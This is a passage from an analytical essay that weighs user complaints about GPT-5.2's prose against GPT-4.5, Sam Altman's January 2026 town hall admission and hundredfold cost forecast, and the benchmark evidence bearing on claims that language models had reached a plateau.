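OpenAI's figures for the two models in the complaint show how its priorities had changed in ten months:

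| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 27 February 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| List price per million tokens, input and output | $75 and $150 | $1.75 and $14 |
| GPQA (PhD-level science questions) | 71.4% | 92.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.0% | 80.0% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Human preference over an earlier OpenAI model in chat | 57% to 63% | not published |

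GPT-5.2 failed a fifth of the software tasks, while GPT-4.5 had failed more than three fifths. OpenAI had also charged more than ten times as much for output tokens from GPT-4.5, the model whose prose people wanted back.

### What users disliked

Mowshowitz compiled the fullest collection of early reactions to GPT-5.2. He asked his readers for their impressions and printed every substantive reply, along with others he found elsewhere. Coders were often enthusiastic, but most people who used the model for conversation and general questions disliked its personality.

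Some users criticized the text itself. Aladdin Kumar said that when he asked GPT-5.2 to explain an answer, it would break off mid-sentence to write that something was wrong and that it was checking. He found the logic very hard to follow, but he called the reply "wonderful" when he instead asked the model to walk him through its thought process. Another user asked it to revise a draft email, and it added irrelevant information. A student who used ChatGPT to write practice exams said the questions had become much worse.

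Others objected to the style. A user called Nostream found GPT-5.2 more robotic than GPT-5.1, with more mathematics and complexity, and complained that it was "trying to sound smart and authoritative". Someone else called the Instant version "colorless". Several people described the model as corporate, but one of them recommended it for the best answer with the least padding and kept GPT-5.1 for brainstorming.

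Its creative work also drew praise. Matt Shumer, who had tested the model before release, asked it to think of 50 plot ideas and then choose one for a story. He wrote that most models stop at about ten, but GPT-5.2 produced all 50. The economist Tyler Cowen claimed that it could write a poem in Spanish as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda. A reader who saw an attempt was impressed that the model could write such a poem at all but rated it below Neruda's median.

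In January, Joe Wilkins covered Altman's admission for the news site Futurism and cited a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta. Wilkins reports that Gupta noticed a "flatter tone", worse translation, inconsistent behavior and a decline in the Instant version. Gupta also found that the model forgot earlier details, contradicted itself and misread cross-references when working with contracts, PDFs and notes in mixed formats.

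Only Gupta's remark about tone clearly concerns prose. His other remarks are about reliability, and they contradict OpenAI, which had advertised better translation in Instant and almost perfect retrieval of details from long texts in one test of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Gupta's explanation was that "Benchmarks are clean" and real documents are not. That is plausible, but his review is one person's experience, and OpenAI ran its retrieval test with Thinking at its highest reasoning level, which Gupta may not have used.

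### How good the evidence is

The individual reactions show that many people disliked GPT-5.2's manner, but they are much weaker evidence that its writing was worse than GPT-4.5's. The people who replied to Mowshowitz were self-selected and knew which model they were using. In the reactions he printed, they compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, Claude or Gemini, but not with GPT-4.5.

Blind comparisons by skilled readers are more reliable. For Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers compared pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The requests included bedtime stories, business documents and emails to landlords. From more than 5,000 comparisons, Surge AI found GPT-5.2 excellent at emails and marketing copy but weak at more creative tasks. It called the chat version "solid" for practical everyday writing.

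In one case, a mother who was obviously venting wanted help with a text message to her partner. GPT-5.2's chat version wrote a message that the judge considered clear, firm and honest. The rival model wrote a formal letter with insulting language that promised the partner plenty of time with the children, even though she planned to leave them with him.

The results take the form of Elo ratings, a system from chess. A difference of *d* points between two models corresponds to an expected share of wins for the higher-rated one of

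1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Surge AI's *Leaderboards* page from April 2026 includes these ratings for GPT-5.2 and for competitors released at about the same time:

| Model | Rating | Expected wins against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,088 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,082 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,047 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 1,029 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 990 | – |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 20 points. GPT-5.2 was behind its main competitors, but its rating implies that professional writers would still prefer its answer to Gemini 3 Flash's more than a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the harshest complaints. The two versions of GPT-5.2 differ by 39 points, so users may disagree partly because they used different versions.

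Surge AI sells training data to AI developers and has an interest in showing that expert judgement is worth paying for. Still, its method suits the question better than that of EQ-Bench, a group of tests graded by another language model. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.2 came third on EQ-Bench in December, but doesn't say on which test. Surge AI found that the grader for EQ-Bench's creative writing test agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. In one comparison, the grader strongly preferred a story that the human judges rejected. One judge counted four metaphors in the story's first five sentences.

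Hemingway-bench doesn't show whether OpenAI's prose had got worse, because it doesn't include GPT-4.5 or any other OpenAI model from before GPT-5.2. No published test seems to have had the same judges read GPT-4.5's and GPT-5.2's answers to the same writing requests. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API five months before GPT-5.2 appeared, so outside testers could no longer use the API to run the older model on a large set of requests. OpenAI could have run both models itself, which gives Altman's acceptance of the complaint some weight, but it has not published a comparison.

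LMArena's votes allow a rough comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2. In February 2026 the website AIgazine reported that an updated chat version of GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1,478, 40 points above the earlier version. The earlier version was therefore at about 1,438, almost level with GPT-4.5's 1,441 in October. With a three-point difference, voters would be expected to choose GPT-4.5 about 50.4% of the time.

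However, ratings from different dates are not strictly comparable. On Hemingway-bench, the rating of GPT-5.2's chat version fell from 1,029 to 991 between the April edition and a later one with more models, while its lead over the other version of GPT-5.2 hardly changed. A shift of that size on LMArena would be far larger than a three-point gap. LMArena's votes also cover much more than prose, and Surge AI argues that voters who spend a few seconds on each pair tend to reward confident phrasing and polished formatting. The ratings are therefore consistent with a real decline in GPT-5.2's writing but do not demonstrate one.

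## What Altman said on 26 January 2026

Altman accepted the complaint about GPT-5.2's writing at a live event he had announced the day before. In a post on X reproduced by ASCII.jp (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was holding a town hall for "AI builders" and wanted their feedback as it began work on a new generation of tools. He called the format an experiment. The 59-minute event streamed on YouTube at 4 pm Pacific time on Monday 26 January, according to the notes in Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026). Benzinga reported that developers could send in questions beforehand, but the questions about writing and price both came from people in the room, so Altman was probably answering them without a script.

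Several English accounts quote parts of Altman's answers. The fullest transcript is in Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026). "Ultraman" appears in the title because Chinese media often write Altman's name with the same characters as the Japanese superhero's. The transcript was translated from English into Chinese and back, so it is useful for who spoke and in what order, but not for anyone's exact words.

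Most of the hour covered other subjects. Altman said OpenAI would "dramatically slow down" its growth in staff because it could do more with fewer people (Gairola, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*). He called biology "a reasonable bet" for where AI might go visibly wrong in 2026. He also said he had resolved never to give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, unsupervised access to his computer, but gave in after about two hours.

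### The admission about writing

According to the Wallstreetcn transcript, Ben Hylak, chief technology officer of the company Raindrop, asked whether models would become specialised or stay general, and used writing as an example. He said GPT-4.5 was the first model he had found really good at writing, but people on X were now complaining about GPT-5's prose in ChatGPT. He granted that GPT-5 was better at using tools and working as an agent, but its abilities seemed to him to have become uneven, far stronger in coding than in writing.

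"I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, as quoted by Search Engine Journal. He said OpenAI would make later versions of GPT-5.x "hopefully much better at writing than 4.5 was". He explained that the company had decided, he thought "for good reason", to put most of its effort into making GPT-5.2 "super good at intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering". It had limited bandwidth, he said, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

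Altman therefore defended the priority while regretting one of its results, and he didn't announce a change of course. In Wallstreetcn's version, he adds that this was an especially important time to improve coding ability and that OpenAI would try to catch up quickly in other areas.

He did not explain what he meant by bandwidth, which could be researchers' time, computing power, or the number of qualities a team can check before a release. Neglect explains why a skill would stand still better than why it would get worse. For GPT-5.2's prose to decline, OpenAI must either have dropped some of the work that kept earlier models readable or have added training that did harm, and Altman didn't say which. He also didn't mention model size. GPT-4.5 was very large, so some of the difference between it and GPT-5.2 may have had little to do with how OpenAI divided its effort.

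It isn't clear how many models the admission covers. Hylak had asked about GPT-5, and Altman said he had screwed "that" up before he mentioned 5.2. Search Engine Journal applied the remark to GPT-5.2, while Stellar Moments wrote of a regression in GPT-5. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) referred to some versions of GPT-5. Altman's explanation fits only the reading limited to GPT-5.2, because it concerns the effort that went into that model. If the prose had already become worse in GPT-5, as at least one user of OpenAI's developer forum complained, decisions about GPT-5.2 could have left the problem unfixed but not caused it.

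The promise is more definite. Altman chose GPT-4.5 as the standard, rather than GPT-5.1, the version immediately before GPT-5.2. He also referred to GPT-5.x versions, so an improvement that arrived only with GPT-6 would not strictly fulfil the promise. But he said "hopefully" and gave no date.

According to Stellar Moments' summary, Altman defined good writing as clear thought, not beautiful prose. His example was a model that builds a complete application. The developer wants the text inside the application to read well, and wants the model to communicate clearly and with some personality while it works. A model that is "hard to read" fails that standard. But the standard leaves out much of what people had valued in GPT-4.5, such as its sympathetic reply to the user who had failed a test. It also leaves out most of what makes fiction good, and Surge AI's expert judges had found GPT-5.2 weak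 at creative work. A later model could meet Altman's definition by writing excellent emails and reports without being any better at stories.

Altman believed a single model could do all of this well because intelligence is "a surprisingly fungible thing". Fungible goods are interchangeable, like dollar bills. On this view, writing good code and writing good prose draw on largely the same ability.

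If that were literally true, OpenAI's work on reasoning and code would have improved the writing too, and the problem Hylak described would hardly have arisen. Yet GPT-5.2 fixed twice as many software bugs as GPT-4.5 while users complained about its sentences. The admission is compatible with a weaker version of the idea, that one model can learn both skills but its developers have to train and check each of them. On that view, the poor prose resulted from OpenAI's priorities, and a later version could correct it. Futurism instead connected the admission with a perception that language models were reaching a plateau.

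### The price forecast

The next question in the Wallstreetcn transcript came from the chief technology officer of "Unifi" (probably Unify), a company that automates sales and marketing. The company wanted to run millions or even hundreds of millions of AI agents for its clients around the clock, but cost limited it. The officer asked what developers could expect from small models and falling costs in the coming months and years.

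The questioner also quoted Altman's phrase "intelligence too cheap to meter", meaning so cheap that nobody would bother to bill for each use. Altman had said in July 2025 that OpenAI looked "about to deliver" it (Fortune, 2025).

A rough calculation shows why such a company would worry. If each agent produces 100,000 output tokens a day, including its reasoning, a million agents produce 100 billion. At GPT-5.2's list price of $14 per million output tokens, that costs $1.4 million a day. At a hundredth of the price, it costs $14,000 a day.

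The customer would not necessarily spend less. If it used the lower price to run 100 million agents instead of one million, it would again pay $1.4 million a day. Altman had written in *Three Observations* that "lower prices lead to much more use".

Altman answered that he thought OpenAI should be able to provide intelligence at GPT-5.2's level by the end of 2027 for "at least 100x less", in the words of Stellar Moments' notes.

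Accounts differ on who gave the figure of at least 100 times. A translated transcript from the Chinese technology site 36Kr attributes it to someone in the audience. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, Altman invites guesses, says he will otherwise make a prediction himself, and then gives the figure. Stellar Moments and Tarre also attribute it to him. The forecast is very probably Altman's own, since a transcriber who heard him invite guesses could easily have mistaken his next words for someone else's guess.

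At the end of the session, Altman asked the audience to imagine a model 100 times as capable as the current one, with 100 times the context length (the amount of text it can take in at once), 100 times the speed and a hundredth of the cost. He said OpenAI would build such a model but gave no date. He seems to have used 100 as a round number for a very large improvement, and may not have calculated it.

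Altman cited OpenAI's progress since o1-preview, the first public version of o1, as evidence that the company was good at lowering costs. List prices give a rough measure of that progress. GPT-5.2's input was about 8.6 times cheaper than the full o1's, and its output about 4.3 times cheaper. GPT-5.2 is also a much better model, so the price of o1's level of ability had fallen further than these figures show. Even so, a hundredfold fall in less than two years would be far larger than the drop between those list prices.

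### Speed, and a condition on the forecast

Altman then turned to speed, which OpenAI had thought about much less. He said more and more customers were asking for faster output rather than lower prices. Some would want the same answer in a hundredth of the time and might pay much more for it. He described cost and speed as very different problems. Serious Insights, in *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, also took him to mean that OpenAI had put cost first.

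Lower cost and higher speed can conflict. Running many customers' requests together on the same chips lowers a company's cost per token, but each customer may wait longer. Developers who pay for speed are partly paying for chips that serve fewer people at a time.

In this part of the answer, Altman also put a condition on the forecast, which is missing from the short version that circulated afterwards. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, he says OpenAI can go a long way in reducing costs if it pushes hard on them and if developers and the market want that. If customers preferred speed, OpenAI could miss the target even if it was right about what was technically possible.

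In June 2026, Altman said that cost was "all of a sudden a huge issue" and the second most common concern he heard from customers, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). He also said it had never come up before, although the questioner in January had named cost as what was holding the company back.

### What would count as 100 times cheaper

Altman did not say whether he was forecasting a price or a cost. The question was about what developers would pay, which suggests a price. Tarre reported that systems at GPT-5.2's level could become about 100 times "cheaper to run", which describes OpenAI's own cost. Outsiders can see the price but not the cost, and one can change without the other. OpenAI might keep part of a saving as profit. It might also sell below cost for a time; by Benzinga's figure, it was spending over $17 billion a year more than it took in.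 A lower price would therefore be poor evidence that the model had become cheaper to run.

Altman spoke of what OpenAI should be able to provide, but a developer who only wants the work done would be just as happy with a cheap model from Google or an open-weight model from China. The usual measure, price at constant ability, includes every seller, so the market could reach a hundredfold price drop before OpenAI did. Altman's "should be able to" is also weaker than a promise to sell such a model.

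It is harder to tell which level of ability Altman meant, because GPT-5.2 was a family of models with several reasoning settings. Wallstreetcn's transcript quotes him as saying "GPT-5.2x or higher", but no model was called GPT-5.2x. The phrase may be a garbled translation of "GPT-5.2 xhigh", the highest reasoning setting in the API, though this is a guess. If it is right, Altman's baseline was the most expensive way to run the standard model, and a cheap replacement would have to match results that GPT-5.2 achieved only after long reasoning.

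Altman did not name a test for deciding whether a cheaper model matches GPT-5.2. One possible test is GDPval, which compares models with human professionals. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Thinking did the GDPval work at less than 1% of the professionals' cost. A hundredfold reduction would bring that below 0.01%, so work for which an expert charged $500 would cost under 5 cents, compared with under $5 for GPT-5.2. Other buyers might care more about software repair or science questions, and a small model could match GPT-5.2 on one of these tests but fall well short on another. In writing, matching GPT-5.2 would mean matching a level that people were complaining about.

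The meaning of "100 times cheaper" also depends on whether the price is for tokens or for finished work. The table divides several prices by 100. The two rows for a question use the earlier example of a 200-token question with a 500-token answer, and the cost of a puzzle comes from *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

| What has to become cheaper | With GPT-5.2 | A hundredth of that |
|---|---|---|
| A million input tokens | $1.75 | 1.75 cents |
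| A million output tokens | $14 | 14 cents |
| A million output tokens from GPT-5.2 Pro | $168 | $1.68 |
| One question, no reasoning | 0.74 cents | 0.0074 cents |
| One question, 5,000 reasoning tokens | 7.7 cents | 0.077 cents |
| One ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, with GPT-5.2 Pro | about $12 | about 12 cents |

A model priced at $1.68 per million output tokens would meet the target if the baseline is Pro's list price, but would be 12 times too expensive if the baseline is the standard model's. The target cost of answering a single question also differs by a factor of about ten, depending only on whether GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering.

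Altman has used both ways of counting. In March 2026 he said that OpenAI's business would "look like selling tokens", which cost more or less depending on the size of the model and the amount of reasoning, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. At the town hall, he made a forecast about a whole job, saying that by the end of 2026, $100 to $1,000 of computing and a good idea would be enough to create software that had once taken a team a year.

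Altman's forecast can't sensibly refer to the cost of a successful outcome, which OpenAI later recommended measuring, because that cost includes people's time. In the earlier example, a correct answer cost 64 cents with reasoning, most of which paid for an employee to check answers. If the model's share fell to a hundredth, a correct answer would still cost 56 cents, about 13% less. Cheaper models could reduce such a total a hundredfold only if people also checked far fewer answers, or none.

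Given the question, the most natural reading is that developers would pay OpenAI a hundredth as much for the computing needed to do the same work, counting savings from both fewer tokens and cheaper ones. A reading based on list prices is also defensible.

### The yearly rate

From 26 January 2026 to 31 December 2027 is 704 days. If the price falls by the same factor every year, a hundredfold fall over that period requires a yearly factor of

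100^(365/704) ≈ 10.9.

The price would have to halve about every 106 days (704 × ln 2 / ln 100). GPT-5.2 had already been on sale for 46 days when Altman spoke, so counting from its release gives a slightly slower rate. The last column shows how far prices would fall over the same number of days under Altman's older rule of a tenfold fall every 12 months.

| Starting date | Days to the end of 2027 | Yearly factor needed for 100 | Total fall under the older rule |
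|---|---|---|---|
| Town hall, 26 January 2026 | 704 | 10.9 | 85 times |
| Release of GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 750 | 9.4 | 113 times |

The forecast is therefore almost the same as the rule Altman published in February 2025, extended over two years, but it adds a named model and a deadline. It is more modest than his July 2025 claim that OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence" more than tenfold in each of the previous five years.

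If prices fell at a steady rate from the date of the town hall to the 100-fold reduction, GPT-5.2's level of ability would cost about 19 cents per million input tokens and $1.52 per million output tokens at the end of 2026. Prices have tended to fall in jumps, when a new cheap model comes out, so a price somewhat above or below that path would be weak evidence of the final result.

Altman's forecast requires costs to fall at or just above the top of the range that studies of whole test runs support, which is 5 to 10 times a year. If costs fell steadily by ten times a year from the day he spoke, they would reach a hundredth of their starting level in late January 2028, less than a month after his deadline. At five times a year, they would take until December 2028.

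## The claim that language models had reached a plateau

Some of the coverage treated Altman's remark about one model's writing as evidence about language models in general. News sites quoted the same few sentences from the town hall but drew very different conclusions.

Search Engine Journal stayed closest to what Altman had said. It described the decline as a trade-off in resources and pointed out that OpenAI's models had previously got worse at one thing while improving at another. It found Altman's direct admission unusual, and advised people who write with ChatGPT to retest their prompts whenever the default model changes.

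Three days after the event, Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "knowingly traded writing quality for technical gains". Altman had said that OpenAI chose its priorities on purpose, but not that it knew the writing would suffer. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* concluded that "there will always be elements of ChatGPT that have to be sacrificed" to improve others, though Altman had said "sometimes" rather than "always".

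In Futurism, which made the claim most strongly, Wilkins wrote that the weak performance of recent versions "hasn't helped the perception that LLMs are hitting a plateau", and cited Altman's admission as a "case in point". The headline said that OpenAI had made the new ChatGPT worse than the previous one, which would be GPT-5.1, but Altman had compared GPT-5.2 only with GPT-4.5, and only on writing. Wilkins acknowledged that ChatGPT had improved since 2022, but asked whether skill in one field would now "come at the expense of a broader skill set".

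### Three claims in one story

The coverage conflated a claim about one model, a claim about how skills affect each other, and a claim about the whole technology, though each needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5. Only a blind comparison of the two models could establish that, and nobody seems to have published one. Altman's admission is still useful evidence because he had good reason to deny the complaint, but it doesn't show how large the decline was.

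The trade-off claim is that gains in code and mathematics now cause losses in other skills. Altman instead blamed neglect, which OpenAI could correct by putting more people and computing power into writing. That might not be enough if training on code itself damaged the model's prose. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.2 can't separate these explanations, because the models differed in much more than the amount of technical training. A good test would give one of two identical models extra training on code and mathematics, then compare their prose.

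The word "now" in that claim also needs support. Nine months before Altman spoke, GPT-4.1 had already beaten GPT-4.5 at code while doing worse on several of OpenAI's instruction-following tests.

The plateau claim is that language models in general have stopped improving, or nearly so. Evidence for it would have to cover the best models from all developers, on many kinds of work, over a long enough period to show the gains shrinking. Altman's admission about GPT-5.2's writing covers one skill in one company's model. When he made it, he also said that OpenAI had chosen to concentrate on reasoning and coding. Its results there had improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so it had not reached a limit in those skills.

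Altman's admission therefore gives almost no support to the claim of a plateau. But advocates of that claim had already made a more serious case for it in 2025.

### The case made in 2025

Much of the case for a plateau grew out of disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025, as many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, used that disappointment as the starting point for a New Yorker essay that month.

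Newport, in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, traces the industry's confidence to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In the paper's formula, the error is proportional to

C^(−0.05),

where C is the computing power. Ten times as much computing power lowers the error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Newport calls this an aggressive curve, but the formula describes small, steady gains at rapidly rising cost. It also says nothing about which abilities a lower error will bring. GPT-3 and GPT-4 made the approach look far more dramatic than that.

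By Newport's account, progress then slowed. OpenAI's next very large model, code-named Orion, disappointed the company in 2024. Grok 3, which xAI trained on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, did not clearly beat its competitors. Developers turned to post-training instead. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and writes that "no amount of tweaking" will turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code, but thought such gains were narrow. In a radio interview, WUSF's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), he said that making models bigger and training them longer "has stopped working across the board".

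Altman had said in February 2025 that Orion was GPT-4.5, so the model whose prose people missed in January 2026 was one of Newport's main examples of scaling gone wrong. Bad prose was not part of the original argument for a plateau, and Newport counted writing among the things that had improved, saying that new models "write in a more natural and fluid way".

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, conceded in *GPT-5* that the new model was "not a terrible model" but called it barely better than xAI's Grok 4, and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. He argued that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data but fail on others. He had found this in experiments in the 1990s, and he cited a new study from Arizona State University that found the same weakness in language models' step-by-step reasoning. He wrote that GPT-5 still failed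 at chess, at understanding images and sometimes at counting.

Marcus defines hitting a wall as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." This is a much weaker claim than a general plateau, and it would fit a model that improved at coding while its prose got worse. Newspapers and websites did not always make this distinction. In *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, Marcus quotes CNN, Futurism and The New Yorker as signs that coverage of AI was moving toward his view. Futurism had therefore been covering the supposed stall for five months when Altman made his admission.

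The most prominent insider to question scaling was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was puzzled that models could pass very hard tests and still make basic mistakes. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

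Sutskever suggested that developers, perhaps without meaning to, choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compared the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He also said that pretraining data was finite, and doubted that a 100-fold increase in scale would transform everything.

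Headline writers took this as the end of scaling, and Sutskever corrected them within days. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote on X on 28 November that the current approach would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

Sutskever therefore rejected the plateau claim outright, and Marcus allowed for progress on some dimensions. Newport came closest to claiming a plateau when he asked on his website whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while", though in the essay he expected "steady but gradual advances" if the sceptics were right. All three agreed that larger pretraining runs no longer brought large leaps. They also agreed that post-training produced abilities too narrow to make up for this, a claim that could be tested by measurement.

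### What researchers had measured by January 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. METR's task length is the time a skilled person needs for tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI published both sets of figures with data up to December 2025:

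| Model | Released | Capabilities index | METR task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-4o, updated version | November 2024 | 129.8 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
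| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | – |

The table partly supports Newport. Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4 and scored less than one point higher. GPT-4.5, which came from a huge pretraining run, scored below the smaller reasoning model released two months earlier. But the slow period had ended well before Newport wrote.

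Epoch AI estimated when it ended by fitting the highest score at each date with a line that can bend once:

best score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀).

Here t is the date in years and t₀ is the date of the bend. The score rises by b points a year before the bend and by b + c points a year afterwards. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with a rise of about 8 points a year before it (90% interval 6 to 11) and about 15 after it (13 to 18). The date is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

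If language models had reached a plateau, the second part of the line would be nearly flat. Epoch AI's method could have missed a slowdown in late 2025, because it did not allow a bend near the end of the period. But the record rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 154 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a little over three months, about the same pace as before.

METR's estimates also kept rising. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR estimated the task length at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. These estimates are rough, ranging from 75 to 350 minutes for that model and from under two hours to more than 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Three days after the town hall, METR revised its method and added more long tasks. The new figures implied that task lengths had grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023, doubling every 131 days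 rather than every 165.

Epoch AI attributed the disappointment with GPT-5 to the frequency of releases. The index rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but other models came out in between, so anyone already using o3 saw a gain of only about 3 points. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had overhyped and botched the launch, but in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* he judged at least two of GPT-5's three main versions the best in their class.

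Casual users also saw less progress than the index showed, because Epoch AI tests models at high reasoning settings. In a later edition of the index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and the quick version, GPT-5.5 Instant, scores 143.6. The Instant model, from May 2026, was about 14 points ahead of GPT-4o but below o3, which was a year older. Someone who used ChatGPT only for quick answers could reasonably have thought that progress was slower than the records suggested.

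A more serious objection is that both measures depend on tests, and scores could rise faster than usefulness if Sutskever was right about how developers choose their training tasks. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than those of 2024. Both measures are also of little use for judging prose.

Some experienced users did notice a difference, at least in programming. On 4 January, three weeks before the town hall, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to him to be an "inflection point", after which many harder coding problems became solvable. His post was one programmer's impression, but it concerned real work and the model that Futurism soon presented as a sign of a plateau.

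There was one good reason to expect a slowdown later. Epoch AI had warned in December that AI companies could keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning at the current rate for at most a year or two, so the unusually fast progress of 2024 and 2025 "could soon slow down".

### What happened in 2026

The index had shown no slowdown by September 2026. Using data from the start of that month, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models were released in September 2024. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in December 2025 with 155.1, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026.

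For the rest of the summer, no model in that dataset beat Claude Fable 5, which might have looked like the start of a plateau. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That was almost exactly what the earlier trend had implied for mid-September. In November, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, so newer scores may not be comparable with these.

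Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it examined in April. METR's estimated task length had reached about 17 hours that month, according to Globaia, more than three times the revised figure for Claude Opus 4.5. METR considers estimates above 16 hours less reliable because it has too few tasks that long.

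Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, cover a longer period. Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because Phan and colleagues tested models without tools and had chosen questions that the models of the time got wrong. Even so, such a large rise in less than two years is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

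The results on Marcus's chosen test are more mixed. IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 & ARC-AGI-2* (2025, updated in September) reports that GPT-5.2 solved about 54% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2025 and that the best result had reached 98% by April 2026. The puzzles' designers then introduced ARC-AGI-3, on which the leading models scored nearly zero. The rise on ARC-AGI-2 shows how quickly developers could overcome a particular weakness, but the models' failure to carry that success over to an unfamiliar kind of puzzle is what Marcus would predict.

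OpenAI's work in mathematics is harder to explain as training for a known test. In October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), together with a version verified by the proof checker Lean. Nobody had proved the local smoothing conjecture before, so the models could not have learned the proof from their training data.

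The proof does not show that models have become equally good at work that no program can check.

### What remains of each claim

The claim that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5 is credible, mainly because OpenAI's chief executive accepted it. Neither the index nor the mathematics is evidence for or against it. Complaints about the prose of OpenAI's models returned with GPT-6, so the problem was not confined to one release, but recurring problems with prose would not mean that progress had stopped in general.

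The claim that language models had reached a plateau already fit the evidence poorly in January 2026, and the next ten months showed that it was wrong. Its advocates had a point about pretraining. On Epoch AI's index, the top score among models without reasoning rose by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. But they were wrong to expect little from post-training, because progress became more than twice as fast once developers relied on it more heavily. That faster rate also includes any gains from better pretraining, since Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

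None of this settles the trade-off claim, since a model that proves theorems but writes badly is what one would expect if technical training harmed prose. Even technical skills did not advance together. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

Comparisons with competitors count against the stronger versions of the claim. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on the general index and Claude Opus 4.5 slightly lower, but the professional writers in Surge AI's blind test preferred both to GPT-5.2. A model could therefore roughly match GPT-5.2's technical ability without writing the way it did. Google's and Anthropic's models might still have written better with less technical training, but finding out would require an experiment that changes only that training.

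## Why training on code and mathematics can make prose worse

Altman blamed neglect for GPT-5.2's poor writing, which implies that OpenAI could fix it by working on writing again. Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, gave a different explanation in autumn 2026. It appeared in "LLMs That Write Well", an entry in *Requests for Startups*, the firm's list of companies it would like to fund. Friedman wrote that models had become worse at writing as they got better at code and mathematics, because the rewards that make them good at code "actively flatten voice and style". He called this "a structural issue", not a temporary glitch.

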